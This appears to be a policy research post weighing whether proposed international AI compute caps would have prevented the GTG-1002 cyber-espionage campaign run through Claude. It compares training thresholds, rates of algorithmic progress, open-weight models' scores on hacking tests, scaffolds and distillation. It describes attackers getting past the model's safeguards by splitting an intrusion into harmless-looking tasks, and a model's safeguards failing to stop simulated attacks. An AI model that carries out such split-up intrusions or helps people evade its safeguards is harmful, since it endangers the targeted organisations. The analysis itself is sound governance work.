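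A developer would need advance approval to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Under the procedure in MIRI's *Summary*, the developer would give an international technical body the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree to the run. The technical body could then examine the model during training and pause the run if it found something alarming. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission. MIRI chose that floor so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident.

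Post-training has its own limit of 10^23 FLOP. Without that limit, a developer could presumably get around the ban by training a large existing model further.

The 16 H100 chips that would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and use up the post-training allowance in about 73 days. Sixteen such chips cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own about that many. Any larger cluster would have to move into a monitored facility.

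The agreement would allow special permissions for purposes such as safety testing, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. MIRI's examples do not include cyber defence, although negotiators could add it.

The exemption for existing models matters much more for a case like GTG-1002. People could keep using any model made before the agreement, whatever its size, and post-train it with up to 10^23 FLOP. For a model of Sonnet 4's estimated size, that is 0.2 per cent of the original training compute. Heim and Koessler mention a typical addition of around 1 per cent, which would be 5 × 10^23 FLOP, five times the allowance. Anthropic could therefore keep selling such a model and adjust it slightly, using less compute than developers normally do.

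What the exemption covers depends on when the agreement starts. MIRI imagined its agreement taking effect one to two years after the time of writing, so in late 2026 at the earliest. The exemption would then cover the model used in the 2025 campaign and every stronger model released before the agreement started, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as Critical for cybersecurity. If the same agreement had started in January 2025, Anthropic could not have trained Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.

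The technical body could later revise the limits unless the United States or China objected, and its director could make an emergency change for up to 30 days without either country's approval.

### Why MIRI would ban training a model that people may keep using

MIRI's cap would let Anthropic keep selling Opus 4 but not train another model like it, because the cap is aimed at superintelligence. MIRI judged that the frontier models of late 2025 were not yet dangerous "in the relevant sense", so it saw no need to take them away. But a developer with better methods might get a much more capable model out of a new run of the same size. MIRI hopes that the level of ability it considers unacceptable lies above today's best models, but it doesn't know how far above, so it recommends a cap below them.

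MIRI's stated aim is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk, and it accepts that too low a limit would forgo "a huge amount of value". Uncertainty about how much compute a superintelligence would take leads it to propose a lower limit. Scaling laws are little help because they assume fixed algorithms and data quality, and both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks solid forecasts might become possible once an agreement had stopped that progress, but governments would have to choose a limit before then.

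MIRI is betting that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods known when the agreement starts. To keep newer methods out, inspectors would probably check monitored runs against a list of permitted algorithms, all predating the agreement. MIRI is also betting that 10^22 FLOP, the level below which nobody checks, would not be enough even with illegally developed methods.

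MIRI justifies such caution by comparing the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away it is, and so should brake hard. The comparison is persuasive if one already accepts that more training would lead to a catastrophe, which many people doubt. The driver also loses almost nothing by braking, whereas MIRI itself says that a cap has real drawbacks.

A higher limit would make inspection easier, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much harder to hide than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, but MIRI decided not to weigh this heavily. It also chose a low limit because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, so a model trained at the limit would be more capable by the time an agreement started.

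MIRI is also concerned about existing models. It points out that developers can no longer rule out that their models give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and that OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It worries about automated researchers partly because their widespread use would make a ban on research harder to check. These examples don't include hacking. MIRI could accept everything Anthropic reported about GTG-1002 and still keep both its limit and its exemption.

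### Proposals with other limits or no exemption

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, had proposed the same limit of 10^24 FLOP two years earlier. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of any civilian or military system above it. The proposal does not exempt existing models, so Anthropic would have had to shut down every candidate in the table. Developers and users of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to follow safety rules, such as outside audits and information security requirements. States would meet at least once a year to review the limit, which Miotti expected them to lower.

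Miotti also defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do much of their training with shorter numbers, which are quicker to process. Taken literally, the definition would not count that training, so a final treaty would need a rule for converting between kinds of operation.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several more proposals. Robert Trager and his co-authors would require a licence for training above 10^24 FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI would start regulating at 10^25 and use test results to help decide whether a model may go ahead. A draft by Tolga Bilge would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a single international laboratory and forbid even that laboratory to go beyond 2.5 × 10^25. That upper limit is slightly above Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 and slightly below the estimates for the Sonnet models. The gap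 between the limit and the Sonnet estimates is smaller than the likely error, so Bilge's laboratory might or might not have been allowed to train a Sonnet model.

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty instead of a fixed ban. They leave the numerical threshold to government AI safety institutes. Models above it would undergo audits during development, and states would pause the work if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. Such risks include malicious use, malfunctions and loss of control. States could therefore pause work on a model because of its hacking ability, even if it was far from superintelligent.

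Auditors would probably not have stopped the Claude model. The British and American institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, but Britain's institute has warned that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. GTG-1002 also got its results by splitting attacks into harmless-looking jobs inside its own scaffold. To stop the model, auditors would have had to build a similar scaffold, see what the model could do in it, and judge the result unacceptable.

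*How to Catch a GPU* includes draft agreements with limits as high as 10^27 FLOP. That is about twice the largest training run on Epoch AI's list, xAI's Grok-3, which Epoch estimates at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so a limit that high would have allowed every Claude model that might have been used. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would have been close to the frontier in early 2025, when Grok-3 became the first model that Epoch put above that level. Epoch expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, which would leave the cap well below the frontier.

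Setting the limit at the largest training run so far would not freeze AI ability, because developers would keep getting better models from the same compute. MIRI notes that someone worried about job losses might want a complete freeze, since even small improvements could matter for employment. A complete freeze would require a limit some way below the frontier.

None of the thresholds already in law forbids a training run because of its size. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch estimates that all the listed candidates exceed that. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A 2025 state law requires developers above the same threshold to publish their safety measures and report serious incidents. Opus 4 might fall under the California law, but the Sonnet models probably would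 not.

In the table, "a similar model" means one trained with about as much compute as the Claude candidates. The last column covers the case where the existing model predates the agreement.

| Proposal or law | Level (FLOP) | Could a developer train a similar model anew? | Could people still use the existing one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24 | No | Yes, with up to 10^23 of further post-training |
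| Miotti | 10^24 | No | No |
| Trager and co-authors | 10^24 | Yes, with a licence | Yes, because the licence is for training |
| Bilge | 10^23 for ordinary developers, 2.5 × 10^25 for the joint laboratory | No, except possibly the joint laboratory | Probably, because the limit is on development |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | Depends on test results | Depends on whether the tests also apply to older models |
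| Scholefield and colleagues | Left to safety institutes | Yes, unless audits found an unacceptable risk | Probably, because the pause is on development |
| Highest limit in *How to Catch a GPU* | 10^27 | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Yes, with extra duties | Yes, with extra duties |
| California's 2025 law | 10^26 | Yes, with duties if above the level | Yes, with duties if above the level |

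MIRI and Miotti set their caps at the same level, but only Miotti's treaty would have taken the model away from the attackers. When a campaign uses a model already on the market, the rule on existing models matters more than the level of the cap.

### If the target were cyber misuse

Scher and colleagues class large-scale cyberattacks as catastrophes that humanity could probably survive. Their main concern is AI that permanently escapes human control, which they expect could lead to extinction. Anyone who wanted a cap to prevent campaigns like GTG-1002's would have to reconsider most of MIRI's choices.

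The exemption for existing models would be the hardest to keep. MIRI can leave these models in use because it doesn't consider them dangerous in the sense it is concerned with. But if the danger is automated spying, and if Anthropic's account is right, at least one existing model has already been used for it. Governments would then also have to withdraw existing models or control who can use them. Miotti's draft asks states to practise emergency plans that include cutting off access to a dangerous model through its developer's servers. That could work for Claude, but would hardly work for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

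The 10^24 FLOP limit would also need a new justification if it were meant to stop hacking. MIRI is betting that this much compute is too little for superintelligence, which by definition far exceeds human ability. Running an intrusion with an operator's help requires much less ability, and the GTG-1002 campaign suggests only that somewhere between about 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP was enough in 2025. Smaller models might have been enough too. Scher and colleagues mention two near-frontier models not far above their limit, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. A cap meant to stop hacking would have to take account of what models of that size can do and how quickly the necessary compute is falling.

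This doesn't necessarily call for an even lower cap. MIRI wants a wide safety margin because it thinks nobody could recover from creating a superintelligence too early, whereas governments and companies can recover from most intrusions, even very damaging ones, and change the rules afterwards. MIRI also objects that testing finished models may come too late to contain them. That objection is weaker for hacking, because a developer that finds alarming hacking ability in a new model can choose not to release it, provided nobody steals it. The conditional treaty's method of testing models and pausing the dangerous ones therefore looks more reasonable for preventing intrusions than for preventing superintelligence, although it would need tests that show how much a model helps a skilled attacker.

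A hacking cap would also be difficult to keep narrow. On its summary page, Anthropic attributes the attack to three things that were absent or much less developed a year earlier: the models' general intelligence (including coding skill), their ability to act in long loops with little human input, and their access to software tools. Only the intelligence is fairly directly connected to training compute, and ordinary programmers pay for all three. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic adds that the greater risk comes from attackers working faster and more widely at every stage of an intrusion, rather than from the AI-written exploits that worry many commentators. A cap low enough to prevent AI from helping attackers in this way would probably also stop developers from training a good new coding assistant.

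MIRI's plan deals with hostile cyber operations partly through a separate promise. In MIRI's sketch of how the plan could be adopted, the United States and China would first jointly commit not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The commitment would apply to models of any size, including existing ones. It might not have covered most of what GTG-1002 did, since stealing data from a technology company is not obviously an attack on critical infrastructure. It would also be hard to enforce against a government that denied any connection with the hackers.

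## How soon could models trained below a cap do the same?

The comparison between Claude and the proposed caps holds only for the methods used in 2025. Through algorithmic progress, developers keep finding ways to reach a given ability with less training compute. A model trained under a cap of 10^24 FLOP may eventually be able to do what Claude did for GTG-1002. Published estimates of the yearly reduction in required compute range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold.

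### Measuring the fall

According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3, the next best open model at the time. Epoch credits three techniques: a more compact way of storing text the model has already processed, better use of designs that activate only part of the model for each word, and training the model to predict several words ahead.

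Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured such gains across many models. They began with a scaling law that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The other letters are constants, and E is the part of the loss that more parameters or data can't remove. Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each piece of data count for more in later years, so that a newer model performs like an older one with a larger N and D. For models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year. This estimate covers only pre-training, the large initial run, and leaves out any gains from post-training.

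Several other estimates are close to this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 forum post, cites a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It also cites an estimate of about 3 times by Gundlach and colleagues, who used prices for open models and subtracted the effect of cheaper hardware. Ho and colleagues estimated about 6 times a year, with wide uncertainty, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), which puts results from different tests on one scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for ten times or more, and warns that relaxing the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

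MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to reach a level of ability falls after some model first reaches it. For each of several scores on a general index of AI ability, MIRI drew a line through the models that had reached the score with less compute than any model before them. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to the lines MIRI trusted more shows a 57-fold fall, which MIRI rounds to 60.

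How quickly other models catch up to the leading one is the right thing to measure here, because an attacker can use any model that can do the job, even if better ones exist. Catching up is also naturally faster than advancing the frontier, because followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the leading model's outputs.

MIRI's numbers are uncertain, though. The separate lines fall by a factor of between 2 and 30,000 a year, and a commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* said this spread suggested the method was unreliable. The commenter also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. MIRI reran the analysis without them and got 44 instead of 57, with the median still at 16, and the commenter withdrew that objection. Two other objections remain. Newer models may be better tuned to the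 tests, and many of them use more computation while answering, which the training total doesn't include.

The two forecasts were fairly close. The commenter forecast that a score DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached in September 2025 with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP a year later, nearly 13 times less. MIRI expected a 20-fold fall over the coming year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure would lie between 2 and 200. That range is too wide to rule out much, but both thought that 3 times a year was too slow for catch-up.

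### From a rate to a date

If a model took C FLOP to train, the cap is L, and the compute needed to train a model with the same ability falls by a factor of r each year, a model trained within the cap could match it after log(C/L) / log(r) years. Suppose the model in the 2025 campaign took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch's speculative figure for Claude Sonnet 4. The compute needed would have to fall by a factor of 50 to meet a cap of 10^24 FLOP. If it falls by a factor of 3 each year, that would take log(50) / log(3), or about 3.6 years. The last column below uses Epoch's estimate for Opus 4 instead.

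| Fall in compute per year | Years until 5 × 10^25 fits under 10^25 | Years until 5 × 10^25 fits under 10^24 | Years until 1.5 × 10^26 fits under 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 6 times | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 16 times | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 60 times | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Anthropic released Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Counting from then, the middle column gives dates of roughly December 2028, July 2027, October 2026 and May 2026. At the fastest rate, a developer could already have trained an equally able model under the strictest of the proposed caps. Uncertainty about the rate shifts the date by more than two and a half years, while confusing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4 shifts it by a year at most.

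### Why hacking may not follow the general trend

All these rates come from general tests or from loss, and none measures break-ins. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that the measured rate depends on the test and the pass mark. If the pass mark is easy, early models can reach it just by using more compute, so better methods seem to contribute little. If it is hard, early models might have needed an impractical amount of compute, so nearly all of the gain looks like better methods. A rate for hacking ability would also depend on the pass mark, and on whether the test was finding a flaw or running a whole intrusion.

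In 2025, DeepSeek's open-weight models already compared better with American models on general ability than on hacking. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in the month of GTG-1002's campaign, scores 144.7 on Epoch AI's general index. That is about the same as Claude Opus 4.1, which came out eight weeks earlier and is the kind of model GTG-1002 could have used. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is four times MIRI's cap but about a fortieth of the estimate for Opus 4. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the slightly older DeepSeek V3.1 trailed American models most in software engineering and hacking. CAISI then found Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, only modestly better than V3.1, particularly in hacking.

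This suggests that the training compute needed for a given level of hacking ability falls more slowly than the compute needed for a given score on general tests, perhaps because developers tune their models to well-known tests. The compute needed for hacking could also fall faster for a while, because companies put enormous effort into coding agents that customers pay for, and much of an intrusion resembles ordinary programming.

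### What a ban on algorithm research would do

The calculation assumes that research continues as usual. MIRI's draft would restrict research on better training methods as well as the training itself, and MIRI expects training compute to track ability more closely under such restrictions. If these restrictions worked perfectly, the compute needed to reach a given ability would stop falling on the day the agreement took effect.

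How much a research ban helps depends on when it starts. Suppose the 2025 ability again took 5 × 10^25 FLOP in May 2025, and the agreement and a perfect research ban both start at the end of 2026. If the necessary compute falls by a factor of 3 a year, it would be about 9 × 10^24 FLOP by then, and with a factor of 6 it would be about 3 × 10^24. In both cases, a new model with that ability would need more compute than the cap allows for as long as the ban held. With a factor of 16, the requirement would already be down to 6 × 10^23, below the cap, and the ban would come too late. If the start were at the end of 2027, a factor of 6 would also be too fast, since the requirement would have fallen to about 5 × 10^23.

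A ban could have an effect without catching every researcher. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most clever methods come from trial and error on plentiful hardware, so scarce compute would have prevented many of them. MIRI's agreement also puts large clusters under monitoring, so experiments would presumably become harder to run.

Data is a weak spot in this plan. Epoch AI suspects that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better training data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) says that DeepSeek's latest post-training "introduces no algorithmic innovation" and that the substantive changes were all in the data, including automated production of practice tasks for agents. An inspector with a list of permitted algorithms might find no violation there. MIRI says only that its agreement would limit improvements in data quality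 "to some extent".

### Checking the rates against real models

Developers of open-weight models often publish enough to estimate the training compute. The usual estimate is six operations per active parameter per training token, where a token is a word or part of one. Only active parameters count because many recent models use a small part of their parameters on any given token. The parameter and token counts below come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*.

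| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

The rule leaves out post-training and some of the computation for long texts, so the real totals are somewhat higher. A cap of 10^24 would make it illegal to train any of the three models, as well as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. A cap of 10^25 would allow the two Flash models, but V4-Pro's total is too close to that cap to tell whether it would be allowed.

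DeepSeek reports that its V4.1-Flash base model, from September 2026, is comparable in knowledge, reasoning and coding to its V4-Pro base model, which came out about five months earlier. V4.1-Flash used an estimated 2.2 times less training compute. If that pace continued, the compute needed for the same abilities would fall by a factor of about 7 a year. This is only one pair of models, compared by the company that made them, but the rate is closer to the middle of the published range than to either end.

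### How well open-weight models hack

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison titled *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, in two ways.

One test had 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suited technical people with little security experience, 25 suited people with one to three years in the field, 19 suited those with three to ten years, and eight suited those with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

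The other test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Each model started with a foothold in the network and had ten runs. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models of its time.

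AISI concluded that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It considers its result on simulated networks the weaker evidence, because it has far fewer networks than tasks. It also warns that the 4-to-7-month estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

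The V4-Pro results are the most useful for assessing a cap because the model's training compute is roughly known. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, after Anthropic had shut down the campaign, and was presumably at least as good at hacking as any model GTG-1002 had. So a model trained with about 10^25 FLOP had probably matched GTG-1002's model on individual hacking skills by April 2026. If the 2025 model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the compute needed for those skills fell fivefold in 11 months, or about sixfold a year. The real rate would be higher if V4-Pro surpassed the older model rather than matching it, and lower if Epoch's figure for Sonnet 4 is too high.

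On whole intrusions, however, V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5 in the simulated network test. Sonnet 4.5 was released only two weeks after Anthropic detected the campaign, and it is unclear whether V4-Pro would have matched the slightly older Claude models. GLM-5.2 very likely would have, since it kept up with Opus 4.5, but its training compute is not known. gmagazine, a site of uncertain reliability, reports that GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters in total, but the rule uses the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens.

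CAISI (2026) rated V4-Pro lower, putting it about eight months behind the American frontier overall, although the gap looked like two months on the tests DeepSeek chose. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, V4-Pro solved an estimated 32 per cent, Opus 4.6 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 71 per cent.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has the strongest result so far among open-weight models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The assessment concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it initial access and told it to attack, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

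Kimi K3 did much worse at writing advanced exploits. Given 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its choice, while the best models did so for 20 of them on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar split. Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from setbacks far better than GLM-5.2, but had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set.

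The weakness in exploits matters little here, because Anthropic found hardly any advanced exploit development in the GTG-1002 campaign. Persistence across many routine steps is closer to what that group needed. But "The Last Ones", like OpenAI's imitation network, has no active defenders. It also doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately included a path through it.

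A developer could probably train a model with most of the 2025 model's hacking skills under a cap of 10^25 FLOP. Public tests don't yet show whether 10^24 FLOP would be enough. MIRI's fastest rate implies that it has been enough since May 2026. No one has shown such a model, but this is weak evidence that it can't be built, because no cap exists and the leading developers have had no reason to train under one.

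There is much less evidence of real intrusions run on open-weight models. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, though it found that the French-speaking activist also had other AI models help check findings. The developer of an open-weight model gets no records when attackers run it on their own machines. However, attackers have gone to considerable trouble to steal keys for closed models, which suggests that in early 2026 they still thought closed models were enough better to justify the effort.

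### Scaffolds

AISI's results suggest why a scaffold would help a permitted model. V4-Pro was good at separate tasks but poor at combining them, and a scaffold that keeps the plan and assigns small tasks, as GTG-1002's did, makes up for that weakness. AISI can't tell from its results whether the models got stuck on the long attack because they lacked a hacking skill or because they lost track of what they were doing. If they lost track, better software might get V4-Pro much further through the attack. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so its scores for them are probably slightly low.

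By 2026, GTG-10007, the Chinese group that included two students, was using an advanced form of such software. Anthropic found that a lead agent divided the work among many subordinate agents running in parallel, and that the system saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions. Nobody has worked out how many FLOP of training a scaffold like this replaces, and the figure would surely differ between models.

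### More computation at the time of use

Giving a weaker model more tries can be cheap. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a full run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro could therefore have 71 tries for the price of one Opus run.

Repeating an attack helps only if the model sometimes succeeds. Kimi K3 finished the simulated attack once in ten runs. If its true success rate is 10 per cent and the runs are independent, 22 runs give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. Against a real company's defences, the runs would probably not be independent.

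This kind of computation is tiny compared with training. Using a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter per token, so processing 100 million tokens with V4-Pro takes about 10^19 FLOP. An attacker could do this 100,000 times before using as much computation as one training run at MIRI's limit.

Long runs also take less computation than they used to. An agent has to carry a growing record of what it has done, and this record used to add more computation to each further step. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that going from 4,000 tokens of context to a million increases the computation per output token by only a quarter. DeepSeek wanted cheaper office and coding agents, but the saving is the same for an agent that spends hours inside a network it has broken into.

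### Copying a stronger model

Distillation, the training of a student model on a teacher model's outputs, needs some compute, but a cap would count only the compute the student uses, not the much larger amount used to train the teacher.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of doing this to Claude covertly, mostly through networks of fake accounts. It gave figures for five of them:

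| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The figures come from Anthropic alone, which competes with these companies and wants governments to act against them. The figures also count exchanges rather than useful training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Moonshot passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented Claude's answers as its own.

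Anthropic says its research, which it hasn't published in detail, found that a distilled model can gain dangerous hacking ability even when the copied exchanges contain little about hacking. The reasoning is that general problem-solving skill carries over to hacking. Zhipu allegedly copied hacking skill on purpose. Before releasing GLM-5.3, its researchers turned public lists of software flaws into practice break-ins, had another American company's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. They had first tried Anthropic's stronger Fable model but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results.

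There are signs that copying other models has limits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so badly on exploits. A distilled model learns from another model's outputs, so if that model refuses to write dangerous exploits, the distilled model rarely sees one.

The compute involved would fit under most of the caps. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were 5,000 tokens long (an invented figure), they would total about 750 billion tokens. Training a model with 13 billion active parameters on all of them once would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is under MIRI's limit of 10^23 for post-training an existing model. A model with 49 billion active parameters would take about 2 × 10^23, twice the limit, so the developer could train it on only about half of the tokens.

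Under a cap, developers using distillation would eventually run out of stronger models to copy. A commenter on MIRI's estimate argued that if fast catch-up depends on copying, someone has to build the expensive model first, so a ban on expensive models would slow the followers too. This is reassuring about superintelligence, but less so about hacking at the level of the 2025 campaign, because models capable of it are already on sale and can be distilled.

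## What would a cap have changed?

No states had agreed on a cap in 2025, so any answer has to rely on release dates and rough estimates of training compute. A cap's start date matters about as much as its level.

### A cap in force before the 2025 models

Miotti published his treaty proposal in 2023, before Anthropic released any of the models that GTG-1002 is likely to have used. If states had put its limit of 10^24 FLOP into force by the start of 2024, those models could not legally have existed, and the group would have needed a model trained with less compute. Even in 2026, nobody has shown that a model trained within that limit can carry out most of an intrusion. If everyone had obeyed the treaty, the campaign Anthropic described would almost certainly not have happened.

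Cheating on the cap would have been possible but hard to hide. By MIRI's figures, 10,000 H100 chips would need about two months to match the training compute Epoch estimates for Claude Sonnet 4. Scher (2025) notes in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that one H100 draws about as much power as an average home, so a secret cluster of that size would have drawn about as much as 10,000 homes.

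A cap would have made the operation more expensive but might not have prevented it, because the attackers might have used more human hackers instead.

A later start would have achieved less. If MIRI's version of the cap had begun in January 2025, the attackers would not have had Sonnet 4 or Opus 4, but they could still have used Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, which would probably have been a much worse tool. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the institute's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025.

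The level of the cap matters too. Under an early cap of 10^26 FLOP, the attackers could probably have run much the same campaign with one of the Sonnet models.

### A cap at the frontier of November 2025

A cap adopted in the month of Anthropic's report would have come too late to stop the campaign. If negotiators had set it at the size of the largest training run on Epoch's list, Grok-3's estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, it would not have prevented a similar campaign later either. Every Claude model the group could have used would have stayed legal, and developers could have trained similar models.

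The cap would also have left room for stronger models. OpenAI's GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so OpenAI could have trained a successor with seven times as much. Better methods would have made the same compute go further. At a threefold gain per year, which is near the bottom of the published range, five months of progress would have had the same effect as about 1.6 times the compute. A model trained at the limit in April 2026 would then have been equivalent to one with about 11 times GPT-5's compute.

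### How much stronger the next models were

The best public measure of later models' ability to carry out cyberattacks is "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI also used to test open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month as Anthropic's report, got about as far as GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

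In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance alone would give the newer version of Mythos Preview a lead this large over the older one nearly one time in five, even if the two were equally good. But the newer version was also the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial systems, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

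The gap looks even wider on separate hacking tasks. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out just after the campaign, succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. Under the same limit, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on AISI's six longest tasks, which each take an expert at least eight hours. In February 2026 AISI had estimated that the length of task models could handle was doubling every 4.7 months. Both new models beat that trend, though AISI says it is unclear whether a faster one has begun.

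These results probably overstate what the models could do to a well-run company. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the models start inside it, whereas GTG-1002 had to get in from outside. The AI Security Institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access. In one respect the results understate what the models can do, because their scores were still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

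None of this shows what a compute cap would have prevented. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the training compute of Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, so outsiders cannot tell whether a cap of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP would have ruled these models out. The test results also do not separate the effect of more compute from that of better data or post-training. AISI notes that a later version of the same model can be notably more capable, as the newer Mythos Preview seems to be. A cap that counted only new training runs could miss such a gain.

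### A cap of 10^24 FLOP with existing models exempt

If MIRI's cap had been adopted in November 2025, attackers would still have had everything GTG-1002 had in September. They might also have had a better model, Opus 4.5, which came out late enough in November that the cap's exact starting date would determine whether it was exempt. Attackers could have repeated the campaign, probably more easily. Public attack frameworks have since made it unnecessary to write a scaffold, and attackers can give an exempt model more tokens.

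This cap would have made the difference for stronger successors. Epoch's estimates for the large Claude models since 2024 are all at least 16 times the limit, so a new model like Mythos Preview would almost certainly have been illegal. However, training may already have begun before November, and the treaty would need a rule for unfinished runs. The case of Opus 4.6 is less certain, because Anthropic has not said whether it trained the model from scratch or developed it from an earlier one, and MIRI would allow up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model.

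Any attack in Anthropic's September 2026 report that relied on a model version from before the cap could still have happened. Anthropic does not say which versions the attackers used, so it is hard to tell how many did.

| Cap | The 2025 campaign | A repetition | Stronger successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP from early 2024, no exemption | Almost certainly impossible with a legal model | Possible once a model under the cap could do the work | Not without much better methods |
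| 10^24 FLOP from January 2025, existing models exempt | Possible only with older, weaker models | Same as for the 2025 campaign | Mostly prevented |
| 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP from November 2025 | Unaffected | Possible with old or new models | Partly allowed, but nobody can say how far |
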